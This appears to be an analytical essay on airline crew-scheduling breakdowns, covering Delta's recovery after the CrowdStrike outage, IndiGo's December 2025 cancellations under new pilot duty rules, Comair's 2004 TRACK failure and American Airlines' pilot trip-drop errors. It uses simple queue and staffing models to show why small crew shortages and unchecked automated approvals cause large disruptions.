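According to Koenig (2024), in *Delta still hasn't totally recovered from the CrowdStrike outage*, Southwest avoided the outage because it did not use CrowdStrike, and Alaska Airlines did not use it either.

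Delta had a good on-time record before the outage. According to the department's figures, its network ranked first or second of ten for on-time arrivals in every month from January to June 2024, then fell to seventh in July.

### Back online but out of date

Delta had its crew-tracking program running again by about 11 a.m. on Friday. But Rahul Samant, its chief information officer, told employees in a video message during the recovery that "everything except that critical system is up and running."

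Both statements can be true. A crew-tracking system consists of a program and a record of where each crew member is, what they are due to fly and how many legal hours they have left. Technicians can restart the program in a few hours, but the record stays as it was before the crash, and the program works from that outdated information until someone enters everything that has happened since.

Delta had held its flights for hours and cancelled more than a thousand, which changed the plans of thousands of crew members. Samant told employees that the crew tracker had more than 2,000 items to fix in its queue (Yamanouchi, 2024, *Why Delta was hit so hard by the global IT outage*). On Sunday, chief executive Ed Bastian wrote that the tool could not effectively process so many changes (*An update to Delta customers from CEO Ed Bastian*).

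Such a queue can last for days if new items arrive almost as fast as the system and its staff clear old ones. Suppose the queue holds *B* items, they clear *m* items an hour in order of arrival, and *n* new ones arrive every hour. A change entered now reaches the record after *B*/*m* hours, and the queue takes *B*/(*m* − *n*) hours to empty. With Delta's 2,000 items and a hypothetical clearing rate of 100 an hour, the record starts 20 hours behind, and how long it stays behind depends on how fast new items arrive.

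| New items per hour | Hours until the queue is empty |
|---|---|
| 20 | 25 |
| 50 | 40 |
| 80 | 100 |
| 100 or more | Never |

An outdated record also creates more changes to process, as Southwest's had in 2022. According to Yamanouchi, Delta would sometimes get one or two crew members to a gate, where they waited hours for the rest of the crew and reached their duty limit. Delta then had to cancel the flight, which added more changes for the crew tracker to process. On Monday, Samant said new issues kept arising.

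Delta tried to clear the queue faster by building extra versions of the crew system on Friday and Saturday. *Green Shoots*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, reports that Delta then had to synchronize its parallel systems. Splitting the work made this extra step necessary, because two copies could otherwise assign the same pilot to different flights.

On Tuesday, Delta told employees that the backlog had fallen by 75% in 36 hours. If the backlog still held 2,000 items when those 36 hours began, Delta was clearing about 42 more items an hour than arrived. If it had kept that pace from Friday morning, it would have cleared the backlog by Sunday.

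### What staff did by hand

Delta's technicians repaired and rebooted the crashed machines by hand. Boies counted 37,000 affected computers, and Bastian spoke of 40,000 servers. Rebuilding the crew record also took manual work, and crew members had to supply some of the facts themselves. When they logged on to sign up for flights, the system prompted them to enter their status, their location and the code of the nearest airport, according to screenshots that CNN saw. Delta also offered premium pay. View from the Wing reports terminal announcements asking anyone who could fly a plane to raise their hand.

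After finding a pilot this way, someone still had to confirm that the pilot could legally work the flight, find the rest of the crew, and make sure nobody else had assigned the same pilot. Kathleen Bangs, a spokesperson for the flight-tracking service FlightAware and a former commercial pilot, told Webster that some Delta pilots were in position and ready to fly but could not get into the scheduling system, or found that it did not recognize them.

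Delta said the crew system needed the most "time and manual support to synchronize", but did not say in its updates how many flights staff crewed without it. The number was evidently too small to keep the schedule going. Cancellations stayed high through the weekend and did not drop sharply until Tuesday, when the backlog was also falling. The manual work seems to have done more to help the software catch up than to replace it.

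Delta depended on its crew record but showed little sign of deferring to it. Managers knew the record was wrong, said so publicly, and asked crews where they were, but they still could not run the airline without it. A possible exception is the case of the pilots who were ready to fly but whom the system did not recognize. If a scheduler had another way to check a pilot's hours and turned the pilot away anyway, that would be deference, but Bangs's second-hand account is too brief to establish whether this happened.

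### Why Delta took longer

Delta blamed CrowdStrike for the outage and said it had more to repair than other airlines because about 60% of its critical applications, including backup systems, depended on Windows. CrowdStrike's lawyer repeated the company's apology but asked why Delta's competitors had recovered faster and why Delta had turned down free onsite help (Carlinsky (2024), in *CrowdStrike Response to Delta Airlines*). Microsoft's lawyer wrote that Delta had refused Microsoft's help every day from July 19 to 23, and that a preliminary review suggested Delta had not modernized its IT (Cheffo (2024), in *Response to Letter Regarding CrowdStrike Outage*). Delta's lawyer, Boies, answered that Delta had invested billions of dollars in IT, according to FLYING's *Delta, CrowdStrike Spar Over July Meltdown*. All three lawyers were preparing for a possible lawsuit.

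Reliance on Windows helps explain why the outage hit Delta so hard on Friday, but it is a weaker explanation for Monday's disruption, when the crew system was the main system still not working. The 60% figure is also hard to interpret without comparable figures for United and American.

Whether the crew system itself ran on Windows is in dispute. Bastian mentioned it while describing Delta's Windows applications, but Cheffo wrote that it ran on the systems of other providers, such as IBM. NBC Connecticut notes that IBM and Amazon had both announced cloud deals with Delta, which makes Microsoft's claim plausible but does not show where the crew system ran. The answer may not matter much for explaining the backlog, because even a crew system whose own servers never crashed could fall behind if failures in other computers stopped the airline for hours and left thousands of changes to process.

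Manual repair of machines, as an explanation, has a similar problem with timing. Samant said that most of Delta's Windows applications were running in time for its first Atlanta flight, at around 7:30 on Friday morning. According to Skift's *Delta Refutes CrowdStrike’s Claims, Says Offer of Help Came Too Late*, Delta also argued that it had restored most of its critical systems before CrowdStrike offered onsite help. If so, slow repairs cannot account for most of the cancellations on Sunday and Monday. Extra technicians might not have helped much by then, because they could not have told Delta where its crews were. Cheffo's letter suggests that Delta refused Microsoft's help because the system in trouble was not Microsoft's.

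Delta's hubs probably made things worse. An application that manages gates in Atlanta, Delta's largest hub, took a couple of hours longer to restart than most others. But American and United have large hubs too. In July, the U.S. Department of Transportation recorded 23,313 domestic arrivals at Atlanta by Delta and its partners, and 25,016 at Dallas–Fort Worth by American and its partners. Delta also stressed that it was the busiest weekend of the summer, with more than 90% of seats booked. Full flights explain why stranded passengers could not get another seat, but not why flights had no crew.

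The crew software fits the timing best. CNN also wrote that Delta appeared to be the only airline whose crew scheduling software was affected. The comparison can't show whether Delta's software was worse than its rivals' or just had a heavier workload. American cancelled a much smaller share of its flights on Friday, so its crew system may never have had a comparable queue.

Spirit cancelled nearly a third of its flights on Friday, but OAG found that the share had dropped to just under 10% by Sunday. So an airline could lose a large part of its schedule on the first day and still recover quickly. However, Spirit's network is far smaller than Delta's, so it had far fewer changes to process. United is closer to Delta in size, and it recovered after 1,706 cancellations in three days. It is hard to say whether United had better software or a lighter load without knowing how large its crew backlog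 was.

### The closed inquiry and the lawsuits

The Transportation Department classed the disruptions as "controllable" by the airlines and opened an investigation into Delta (Boynton, *Inside Delta's Struggle To Recover After The Global CrowdStrike Outage*). The department received 15,108 submissions about US airlines that month, of which 6,643 concerned Delta (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Air Travel Consumer Report*, 2025).

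The department closed the investigation in November 2025, but the closure became public only in June 2026, when Politico reported it and Delta confirmed it to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The department said that Delta had given passengers prompt refunds, adequate help with baggage, and appropriate assistance for people with disabilities. It directed Delta to tell passengers in good time about their right to a refund. The investigation was about the treatment of passengers, so its closure does not explain why the crew system fell behind.

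Delta and CrowdStrike are disputing blame in court. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024 over losses of more than $500 million. On the same day, CrowdStrike asked a federal court to rule that their contract limited its liability. The limit is twice the price of Delta's subscription, and Carlinsky put it in the single-digit millions. It does not apply to gross negligence.

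In May 2025, the Georgia judge let Delta pursue its gross negligence and computer trespass claims and a narrow fraud claim, but dismissed its other fraud claims. The surviving gross negligence claim is the one that could remove the cap on damages, though Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta* says the court dismissed the most serious claims. The two companies' suits were still pending in June 2026. So were passengers' class actions against both, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, although a federal judge in Texas had dismissed one against CrowdStrike a year earlier.

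The lawsuits could produce better evidence about the crew system than the federal inquiry did. Carlinsky demanded that Delta preserve its disaster recovery plans and any tests of them, five years of assessments of its IT, and records of how its crew and flight scheduling technology interacts with its other software. Those documents might show whether Delta had ever practiced restarting its crew tracker with thousands of changes waiting.

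## IndiGo, December 2025: a schedule with too little slack

IndiGo, which operates roughly two-thirds of India's domestic flights, cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852 between December 3 and 5, 2025, disrupting travel for more than 300,000 passengers. New limits on pilots' working hours had come fully into force a month earlier, and IndiGo had planned its winter schedule with too few captains to meet them. No single storm or computer outage explains the disruption. India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), listed "over-optimisation of operations" first among the causes. IndiGo's trouble began at the planning stage, earlier than at Southwest and Delta, which lost track of crews they already had.

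### What the new rules took away

The regulator announced the rules in January 2024 to reduce pilot fatigue. They took effect in two phases, on July 1 and November 1, 2025, the aviation minister told parliament (Naidu, *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*). They raised weekly rest from 36 hours to 48, and DW reports that they cut the number of landings a pilot may make at night from six to two. Night now runs from midnight to 6 a.m., an hour longer than before, and many duties that include any part of it are limited to ten hours, according to Sam (2026), in *DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027*. The rules also barred airlines from counting a pilot's leave as weekly rest.

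Each of these changes tightens a constraint in the scheduling software. A week has 168 hours, so 36 hours of rest leave 132 for scheduling a pilot's duties, and 48 hours leave 120, which is 9% less. Pilots work far fewer hours than that, so the longer rest rules out some ways of fitting duties together but doesn't cut flying by 9%. The landing limit has a more direct effect. If one crew used to make four landings between midnight and 6 a.m., the same flights now need two crews.

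IndiGo was more exposed to the night limits than most airlines. Former pilot Sohil Handa explained in Newslaundry's *The 2019 rule change that accelerated Indian aviation's growth journey* (2025) that night and early-morning flights are central to the airline's strategy because they keep aircraft in the air and spread fixed costs over more flights.

AFM's *Major Indian Carrier Requests FDTL Flexibility to Manage Pilot Availability* (2025) reports IndiGo's figures on how many more pilots its Airbus fleet needed.

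| | Needed, October 2025 | Needed, November 2025 | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captains | 2,186 | 2,422 | 2,357 |
| First officers | 1,948 | 2,153 | 2,194 |

Both requirements rose by about 11% in a month. The rules reduced how much work each pilot could do, but they may not account for the whole increase, because the regulator had also approved 6% more flights for IndiGo's winter schedule (Tripathi, 2025, *IndiGo scaled up ops but pilot count dipped*).

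### From late November to December 5

IndiGo cancelled 1,232 flights in November. It told the regulator that crew shortages under the new rules caused 755 of the cancellations, while airspace restrictions affected 258 flights and an air traffic control system failure affected 92 (Asia News Network's *IndiGo disruptions* (2025)). By early December it was cancelling 170 to 200 of about 2,300 daily flights.

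At a meeting with the minister and the regulator on December 4, IndiGo admitted that it had underestimated the crew it needed for the second phase. News On AIR's *DGCA Reviews IndiGo After Major Flight Disruptions* (2025) adds that the gap between required and available crew was clearest at night. The airline warned that cancellations would continue for several days, planned to cut flights from December 8, and asked for relief from some of the rules until February 10.

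IndiGo cancelled more than 550 flights on Thursday, December 4, and all its departures from Delhi on Friday. Connor (2025), in *IndiGo cancellations snarl India's air travel for fourth day*, put Friday's cancellations at about 1,000, but the minister said that only 706 flights operated, which implies about 1,600 cancellations. The higher figure also fits the three-day total better, since it leaves about 350 cancellations for Wednesday.

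The government responded by loosening the rules. On Friday the regulator withdrew the clause that stopped airlines from counting leave as weekly rest (South First's *As IndiGo meltdown continues, DGCA drops weekly-rest rule from revised FDTL norms* (2025)), and IndiGo received a temporary exemption from the stricter night limits. Within days the airline was operating more than 1,800 flights a day. The regulator also ordered IndiGo to cut its schedule by 5%, and the ministry then raised the cut to 10%.

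IndiGo had gained few if any pilots during those days. The exemptions again allowed duties that had been illegal since November, and the schedule cuts left fewer duties to fill. This worked much faster than rebuilding crew records had at Southwest or Delta, but it suspended some of the rules' protection against pilot fatigue.

### Sixty-five captains

IndiGo needed 2,422 captains and had 2,357, a shortfall of 65, or 2.7%. It had 41 more first officers than it needed, but they could not fill captains' seats. Counting both ranks, it was only 24 pilots short of the 4,575 it needed. (AFM's article puts the shortfall at 64 because it totals the available pilots as 4,511 instead of 4,551.) The same number of captains would have exceeded October's requirement by 171.

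An internal government review found that IndiGo had plenty of pilots, according to *DGCA committee files report on IndiGo chaos* (Tripathi, 2025). Under the review's benchmark of six crews per aircraft, with two pilots to a crew, IndiGo needed 3,684 pilots for its 307 Airbus aircraft. The review counted 4,575, a surplus of 891. Accuracy Shipping's summary of the story, *DGCA committee files report on IndiGo chaos, contents confidential*, adds that crews were working only 55 of the 100 hours a month that the rules allow, about the same as at other airlines.

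The review suggests that a general shortage of pilots was unlikely, but its benchmark is crude. It counts aircraft but ignores how many hours each one flies and how many of those are at night. Monthly hours are a similarly weak measure, since a pilot who has flown only 55 hours may still be unable to make a third landing before dawn. AFM gives the review's figure of 4,575 as the number of pilots required, so one of the two may have mislabeled it. Using the 4,551 pilots available instead would barely change the surplus.

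Other evidence suggests that IndiGo let its margin shrink. It added 418 pilots in the 2025 financial year, the smallest increase since 2020, and added about 200 daily flights during 2025 (Sharma, *Big expansion, small team*, 2025). It began fresh pilot recruitment only in November 2025, the month the second phase took effect (Business Today, *Flight disruptions*, 2025). IndiGo most likely had enough pilots by ordinary standards, but too few captains to fly its chosen schedule under the new rules. In mid-December, IndiGo officials still denied any pilot shortage and blamed airport congestion and minor technical problems (Business Today, *IndiGo to speed up training upgrade of its pilots amid disruptions*, 2025).

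### Why a small shortage matters so much

A shortage of 2.7% sounds as if it should cost an airline 2.7% of its flights. An example with invented numbers shows why it can do much more damage. Suppose an airline needs 100 crews on a given day, and each crew it rosters has the same independent probability *q* of being unavailable, because of illness, a late inbound flight or a duty limit. If the airline rosters *n* crews, it can cover everything as long as no more than *n* − 100 are missing:

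```
P(full coverage) = Σ C(n,k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(n−k)     summed over k = 0 to n − 100
```

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* crews are missing. Suppose *q* starts at 5% and a new rest rule raises it to 10%.

| Crews rostered | Share of them needed | Full coverage at 5% | Full coverage at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0.6% | Under 0.01% |
| 105 | 95% | 57% | 4% |
| 110 | 91% | 98% | 45% |
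| 119 | 84% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

With 105 crews and 5% unavailable, the airline is short on 43% of days, even though the average number available, 99.75, is almost exactly the 100 it needs. Five more crews reduce that to about 2% of days. After the rule change doubles the absence rate to 10%, the same 110 crews leave the airline short on 55% of days, although the average number available falls only from 104.5 to 99. Restoring the earlier protection takes 119 crews, which means 19 spares instead of 10.

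IndiGo's figures can't go straight into this formula, because the stated requirement of 2,422 captains probably already includes some allowance for leave and training. The example also leaves out that absences cluster, as when fog at one airport delays many crews at once, and that shortages spread, as they did at Delta when crews ran out of legal hours waiting for missing colleagues. Both make real shortages worse. An airline with standby crews can stop the spread at the first flight. Southwest had too few reserve pilots and schedulers for the storm it faced, and IndiGo's margin was negative before anything went wrong.

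### Putting a price on spare crews

In the set-partitioning model, a standby crew adds cost and covers no flight, so the solver leaves it out. A target for utilization, the share of paid crew time spent flying, also favors a roster without standby crews. In the example, utilization is higher with 105 crews than with 110, and highest with 100, although with 100 the airline would almost never cover its whole schedule. The solver makes no error in returning such a roster, because the calculation doesn't include the disrupted days when spare crews would be needed.

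Robust scheduling puts that day into the calculation. The simplest method is a constraint, such as a minimum number of standby crews at each base or a 98% chance of full coverage. Another is to add the expected cost of uncovered work to the objective:

```
minimize     (cost of a crew) × n  +  (cost of an uncovered duty) × (expected uncovered duties)
```

An extra crew prevents a cancellation only if it is available and the others fall short, which happens with probability (1 − *q*) × P(shortage). With 105 crews and *q* at 5%, that is 0.95 × 0.43, or about 41%, so an extra crew is worth its pay for the day if an uncovered duty costs more than about two and a half days of a crew's pay. With 110 crews, the probability is only 2%, and an uncovered duty would have to cost nearly 50 days of a crew's pay to justify adding another.

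Suppose an uncovered duty costs 30 crew-days in refunds, hotels and lost business. The airline should keep adding crews until the next one has less than a one-in-thirty chance of being both needed and available. That means 110 crews when *q* is 5% and 118 when *q* is 10%. If managers leave out the cost of uncovered duties, the same calculation removes all the spares.

A real network is too complicated for a single formula, because crews aren't interchangeable and one delay causes others. Planners can instead generate many possible disrupted days and have the solver look for the schedule with the lowest average cost across them, including the cost of repairing the schedule. It takes less computation to keep the ordinary model and add penalties for fragile arrangements, such as a crew that has to change aircraft during a short connection. Planners can also add slack in the form of time, by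 scheduling longer breaks where delays are most common.

None of these methods corrects a bad forecast. An airline that priced its spare crews correctly but still assumed 5% after the rule change would roster 110 and fall short on most days. IndiGo made this kind of mistake when, by its own admission, it underestimated how many crews the new rules would require.

### The software and the people who set its targets

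The regulator's four-member committee submitted its report in late December 2025. The report is confidential (Patel, 2025, *DGCA committee submits report on IndiGo flight disruption in early December*), so the public evidence is the regulator's summary of January 17, 2026. The summary lists the primary causes as over-optimization, inadequate preparation for the new rules, deficiencies in "system software support", and shortcomings in management structure and operational control.

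The Tribune's *DGCA slaps 22 cr fine on IndiGo over December flight disruptions* quotes the committee's finding that managers had an "overriding focus on maximising utilisation of crew, aircraft and network resources", which cut the buffers in the rosters. IndiGo designed its rosters to keep crews on duty as long as possible. It relied increasingly on deadheading, extended duties and tail swaps (exchanging the aircraft assigned to different flights), and left little time to recover from delays. The committee found that management had failed to identify the weaknesses in its planning, keep enough buffer, or implement the new rules properly.

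The summary gives almost no further detail about the software. The committee examined the programs IndiGo used for rostering and planning, according to The Statesman's *DGCA slaps ₹22.2 crore fine on IndiGo for massive flight disruptions* (2026), but the regulator has not said publicly which program was deficient or how. The software may have applied the new rules badly, forecast crew needs badly, or been too slow at repairing broken rosters, and these faults would have very different implications. The state broadcaster's report, News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026), does not list software among the causes.

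In the findings, "over-optimisation" describes a goal that people chose, though the word can sound like a complaint about an optimizer. A program set to maximize duty periods will produce rosters with long duty periods, and a better program would produce even tighter ones. The airline's managers decided to value utilization so highly and spare crews so little.

The public record shows no sign that IndiGo's planners deferred to software. They may have objected to the rosters and been overruled, or they may have shared management's aims. Accepting a program's low estimate of crew needs without checking it would be deference, but in its request for relief IndiGo cited only "misjudgment and planning gaps" (Storyboard18's *IndiGo seeks DGCA exemption following 'misjudgment' in crew planning* (2025)). The crisis also did not show the dependence on software seen at Southwest and Delta, since there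 are no reports of schedulers falling behind because a program had stopped working.

IndiGo attributed the disruption to technical glitches, bad weather and crew shortages. Airlines need spare crews because they can't foresee the exact day when such problems will coincide, and small problems can combine into a large one when there is no slack. The crew shortage, the largest of these problems, was also predictable, because airlines had known about the rules for nearly two years. The minister told parliament that IndiGo had assured the government it would comply fully and was ready for its winter schedule. Amit Singh, a pilot and safety strategist, told The Core that the airline had not suddenly discovered in December that it was short of pilots.

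Other airlines, including Air India and Akasa Air, adapted to the same rules. This counts against IndiGo, but less than it seems to, because the slack that protected Air India and Akasa was partly accidental. Sharma's 2025 article reports that both had surplus pilots because some of their aircraft were grounded and new ones were arriving late.

### The penalties, and 2026

The regulator fined IndiGo Rs 22.2 crore (222 million rupees). This included a one-time penalty of Rs 1.8 crore for several breaches, and Rs 30 lakh (3 million rupees) a day for 68 days of non-compliance with the new duty rules, from December 5 to February 10. Those 68 days almost exactly match the period of IndiGo's exemptions, so the daily penalty worked somewhat like a charge for using the exemptions.

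IndiGo also had to pledge a bank guarantee of Rs 50 crore. The regulator will release it in stages as it certifies reforms in leadership, staffing and fatigue management, digital systems, and board oversight, according to Sharma (2026), in *IndiGo flight disruptions*. The orders to individual executives were:

| Executive | Order |
|---|---|
| Chief executive, Pieter Elbers | Caution for inadequate oversight of flight operations and crisis management |
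| Accountable manager and chief operating officer | Warning for failing to assess the effect of the winter schedule and the new rules |
| Senior vice president, Operations Control Centre | Warning, removal from current duties, and no further accountable position |
| Deputy head of flight operations; assistant vice president for crew resource planning; director of flight operations | Warnings over staffing plans, supervision and roster management |

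All of these people worked in general management, operations or crew planning. The regulator has not said that it held anyone responsible for the software. It also opened an inquiry into its own conduct on the ministry's instructions (The Wire (2026)).

Mark Martin, an aviation consultant, valued the fine at about $2.2 million and argued that IndiGo had been let off easily (Outlook Business (2026)). The fine comes to roughly Rs 89,000 for each flight cancelled on the three worst days. IndiGo had already refunded more than Rs 750 crore by the time the minister addressed parliament, so lost sales were a much stronger financial reason than the fine to hold spare crews.

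Two inspectors from the regulator monitored IndiGo's control center until December 30. On January 19, the airline reported that it would need 2,280 Airbus captains on February 10 and have 2,400, according to Pune Now's *IndiGo Operations Stabilize Following December Crisis* (2026). A shortage of 65 captains had become a surplus of 120, mostly because IndiGo planned to fly less. Additional captains accounted for only 43 of the 185-captain change. The other 142 came from a lower requirement while the regulator's cut to the schedule was still in effect.

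IndiGo also announced plans to hire more than 1,000 pilots (Outlook Business' *IndiGo to Hire Over 1,000 Pilots After December Flight Cancellations* (2026)). But in the financial year that ended in March 2026, it added 18,000 flights and just 330 pilots (Business Today's *Inside IndiGo’s FY26 hiring gap* (2026)). Elbers left, and the airline appointed Willie Walsh, the former head of the International Air Transport Association, as chief executive (The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026)).

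The dispute over the rules continues. In July, IndiGo's managing director, Rahul Bhatia, said the rules made Indian aviation "uncompetitive" by reducing cockpit productivity, while a pilots' association called them the accepted minimum for safety (Free Press Journal's *IndiGo MD Rahul Bhatia Calls For Review Of Pilot Duty Rules* (2026)). Airlines have argued that full compliance could require about 25% more pilots, more than twice the increase in IndiGo's figures for November 2025.

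In October 2026 the regulator extended its relaxations for a third time, to March 31, 2027. Until then, pilots may make up to three landings in parts of the night if they then rest for twice as long as they were on duty. The regulator has said it will not ease the rules after March (Hindustan Times' *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (2026)). If it keeps to that, IndiGo will again face the limits its schedule could not meet in December 2025.

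## Comair 2004 and American Airlines 2017: hidden limits and unchecked approvals

IndiGo's planners could have predicted their shortage of captains by comparing two numbers. Comair in December 2004 and American Airlines in November 2017 had no such warning, because their crew software seemed to work normally until it failed. Comair's program could process only a fixed number of changes a month, and it stopped on Christmas Eve when a storm pushed the airline past that limit. American's system kept running but let pilots drop thousands of holiday trips that nobody else had agreed to fly.

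### Comair's 32,000 changes

Comair was a regional airline based in Cincinnati and owned by Delta, with about 1,145 flights a day, 1,800 pilots and 1,000 flight attendants. It managed crew schedules in a program called TRACK, which it had leased from the software company SBS International since 1986. TRACK stored each person's assignments and checked them against union contracts and federal limits on working hours.

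The program could handle 32,000 trip transactions in a month, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of December 2004 Holiday Air Travel Disruptions* (2005). SBS told the investigators that the limit was in the program's code and that removing it would take weeks. The limit likely came from the way older programs stored counts, though the inspector general did not establish this. These programs often used 16 bits, one for the sign and 15 for the size, so the largest number they could hold was 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767. A programmer who knew this might have set the limit at the nearest round thousand below it.

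Senior Comair managers and SBS representatives said they had not known about the limit. Normal use had never revealed it. From January to November 2004, Comair averaged about 25,800 transactions a month and never had more than 30,000.

The storm reached Cincinnati on December 22 and left five inches of compacted ice under four inches of snow. Ramp workers needed 8 to 12 hours to dig out each aircraft. Comair flew 56% of its schedule that day, 17% the next and 39% on December 24. Over the three days, the airline entered 6,200 changes in TRACK. At about 10 p.m. on the 24th, the total number of changes for the month reached 32,000 and the program shut down.

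Subtracting the storm's changes leaves about 25,800 transactions by December 21, as many as in an average full month. Either December was already unusually busy, or much of each month's total builds up early, perhaps when schedulers load the month's trips. If December was unusually busy, Comair might have reached the limit before New Year even without a storm.

As a manual fallback, Comair kept essential crew data outside TRACK so that staff could assign crews on paper. The inspector general reports that this method saved seven flights during a four-hour power cut in January 2004. In a 2007 order penalizing Comair, the U.S. Department of Transportation says instead that staff crewed seven flights by hand on the night TRACK failed. Either way, seven flights were a tiny part of Comair's schedule. Early on Christmas morning, managers concluded they could not run the airline on paper and cancelled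 all 1,100 of the day's flights.

Comair and SBS had TRACK working again about 24 hours after it stopped. They restored the records as they stood on December 21, then added only the flights that had flown since. Leaving out the cancelled flights brought the month's total back down to about 25,800. Comair could also update its crew records while almost none of its flights were operating, whereas Southwest in 2022 tried to do so while still flying. But crews and aircraft were in the wrong places, and Comair did not run a full schedule until December 29. From the 25th to the 28th, it cancelled or delayed 3,900 of 4,500 flights.

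An SBS spokesperson blamed the storm, according to InternetNews' *Feds To Probe Comair After Computer Outage*. The storm had cancelled or delayed 91% of Comair's flights before the program failed. But the airline was starting to recover on December 24, and without the shutdown it would probably have flown at least part of its Christmas Day schedule.

### Seven years of waiting for a replacement

Comair had discussed replacing TRACK since 1997, according to *Bound to Fail*, a CIO magazine investigation. That year SBS offered the airline a newer product, but a crew supervisor who had used it elsewhere disliked it, and Comair decided to wait for something better. In 1998 Comair drew up a five-year plan that included retiring TRACK. The airline then prepared for the year 2000, was taken over by Delta, and went through an 89-day pilots' strike and the industry's slump after September 11, 2001.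 It began testing a replacement in June 2004 and expected to switch to it in mid-2005.

TRACK was also harder to replace because the staff knew it well and Comair had built many of its procedures around it. Even the pilots' contract defined a workday the same way the program did. A new system would therefore have changed how people worked. CIO puts the cost of the failure at $20 million, about four-fifths of the $25.7 million operating profit Comair had reported for the previous quarter.

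The U.S. Department of Transportation's 2007 order concerned hotel rooms, which Comair had refused to at least four stranded customers by blaming the weather. Comair argued that the limit was a hidden defect in another company's software that it could not have foreseen. The department rejected this argument because, in its view, Comair only had to foresee that its scheduling system might fail somehow, not the exact fault, and keeping a paper backup showed that it had. The penalty was $75,000, but Comair could avoid paying any of it by spending $25,000 on extra help for passengers and committing no similar violation for a year.

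That reasoning helps with planning as well as assigning blame, because an airline can prepare to lose a program without knowing why it will fail. Comair was prepared for a power cut of a few hours but not for losing the program after a storm. The airline depended on TRACK, but there is no sign that its schedulers deferred to the software.

### American's holiday approvals

Pilots at American could use the company's scheduling system to drop trips assigned to them. A pilot posting in *American Airlines Pilots ALL Get Christmas Off*, a thread on the aviation forum PPRuNe, wrote that the system marked a trip green if a pilot could drop it and red if not. On November 24, 2017, an error made the system show ample staffing for flights that lacked it, according to Schlangenstein (2017), in *American, Pilots Agree on Solution to Staff December Flights*. Pilots could then drop trips even though no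 one was available to replace them.

The error probably lasted only hours. American discovered it on November 24, according to AJOT's *American's Pilots Expose Fragility of CEO's $1 Billion Labor Bet* (2017), and the anonymous pilot on the forum wrote that it lasted "a few hours" before someone turned the system off. Some pilots had noticed something unusual, but a pilot who had just received a holiday had little reason to question it. Their union's spokesperson, Dennis Tajer, said they had told their families they would be home for Christmas for the first time in ten years (Schaper, *American Airlines' Snafu Gives Too Many Pilots Off In December*, 2017).

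AJOT calls the error a "clerical mistake", and Schaper reported that computers had not caused it, though news reports generally called it a computer glitch. Someone may have entered a wrong number or setting that the software then applied correctly.

The Allied Pilots Association, the pilots' union, counted more than 15,000 flights between December 17 and 31 without a captain, a first officer or both. If American's 200,000 December flights were spread evenly over the month, that was about 15% of the flights in that period. On November 30, American said that only "a few hundred" flights still lacked pilots, but the union replied that it could see crew assignments in real time and that thousands were still open (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Airline, union disagree on flights still needing pilots* (2017)). The counts may have differed because American planned to cover many of the open trips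 with reserve pilots and may have left those flights out of its total.

American offered volunteers 150% of their normal hourly pay. The union filed a grievance, saying the airline's restrictions on premium pay and on trading December trips broke the pilots' contract (NPR, 2017). The union had heard of a problem on November 24 but did not learn the details until the 28th, and American's executives later admitted that they should have consulted the union sooner. On December 1, the two sides reached a deal and the union withdrew its grievance (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *American Airlines and pilots association reach a deal*, 2017). Pilots who flew between December 17 and the end of the year would get double pay (Negroni, *This Christmas, SAAnta Pilots Earn Double Time*, 2017).

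An analyst at JPMorgan Chase estimated that the deal would cover about 1,500 flights and add $10 million to American's wage costs. Passengers noticed little disruption, and Cranky Flier's *Just How Did American Perform After Its Pilot Schedule Problem?* found that American completed more than 98% of its flights over the holidays, excluding those of its regional partners. American had 23 days between discovering the error and the first affected flight, while Comair had no warning.

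### Whether American could take the trips back

A similar failure occurred overnight on July 1–2, 2022. American was short of pilots, and an update meant to restrict trip trading instead let pilots drop their trips, according to View from the Wing's *American Airlines May Have Further Sabotaged Their Operation With One Scheduling Mistake*. Pilots dropped about 2,000 trips containing 37,000 hours of flying, which One Mile at a Time's *American Airlines’ Pilot Scheduling Glitch Fiasco* compares to more than 450 pilots giving up a whole month's work.

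| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights missing a pilot, by the union's count | Over 15,000 | Over 12,000 |
| American's first response | Offered volunteers 150% pay and used reserves | Put most trips back on pilots' schedules |
| Final pay | Double for holiday flying | Triple for the affected trips |

American put most of the trips back within hours, so reversing the approvals was technically easy. But the union said management had no right to add trips to pilots' schedules, and its president at first told pilots they were "under no obligation" to fly them (Mui (2022), in *American Airlines pilots will get paid triple because of a computer error*). One Mile at a Time judged the union technically correct, because the contract made no exception for mistakes.

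The agreement of July 6 did not settle whether management had the right to restore the trips. American paid triple for them and agreed to permanent double pay on peak holidays. The union still denied that management had that right, but told pilots to fly the trips. American cancelled about 6% of its flights that day. The union blamed the cancellations mainly on the scheduling error, while the airline's spokesperson did not know how many it had caused, according to CNN's *American Airlines is tripling pilots' pay after a scheduling glitch* (2022).

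An approval is harder to undo than a bad crew plan. Planners can discard a solver's unworkable schedule before crews see it, but once a system approves a day off, employees make plans and may have a right to keep it. American needed to catch the error before the system sent out its approvals.

### Checking the total

Checking entries one at a time would probably not have helped either airline. At Comair, a change entered on December 24 looked the same as one entered on December 3, and the schedules did not get worse as the number of changes neared the limit. At American, a manager reviewing a single request would have seen a pilot who wanted Christmas off and a screen showing enough staff. Each approval could look reasonable even though together they left flights without crews.

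American deferred to its software by letting the approvals take effect unchecked, but there is no sign that an employee looked at a bad approval and accepted it. Because the company had automated the decision, it needed a separate calculation, made for each day and each group of interchangeable pilots, such as the captains of one aircraft type at one base:

```
margin = pilots assigned + pilots in reserve − pilots the timetable needs
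```

Suppose an airline needs 80 captains at a base on Christmas Day and has 80 assigned and 12 in reserve, a margin of 12. If 40 captains ask for the day off and the system wrongly shows plenty of cover, a person checking each request against the system could approve all 40 and leave the base 28 captains short. A rule that keeps the margin at five or more would allow only seven approvals.

The check has to count the crew assignments itself. In 2017, the staffing information in American's system was wrong, so a second program that read the same information would have repeated the mistake. The union was using crew assignments to dispute the airline's figures, so the data for an independent count existed.

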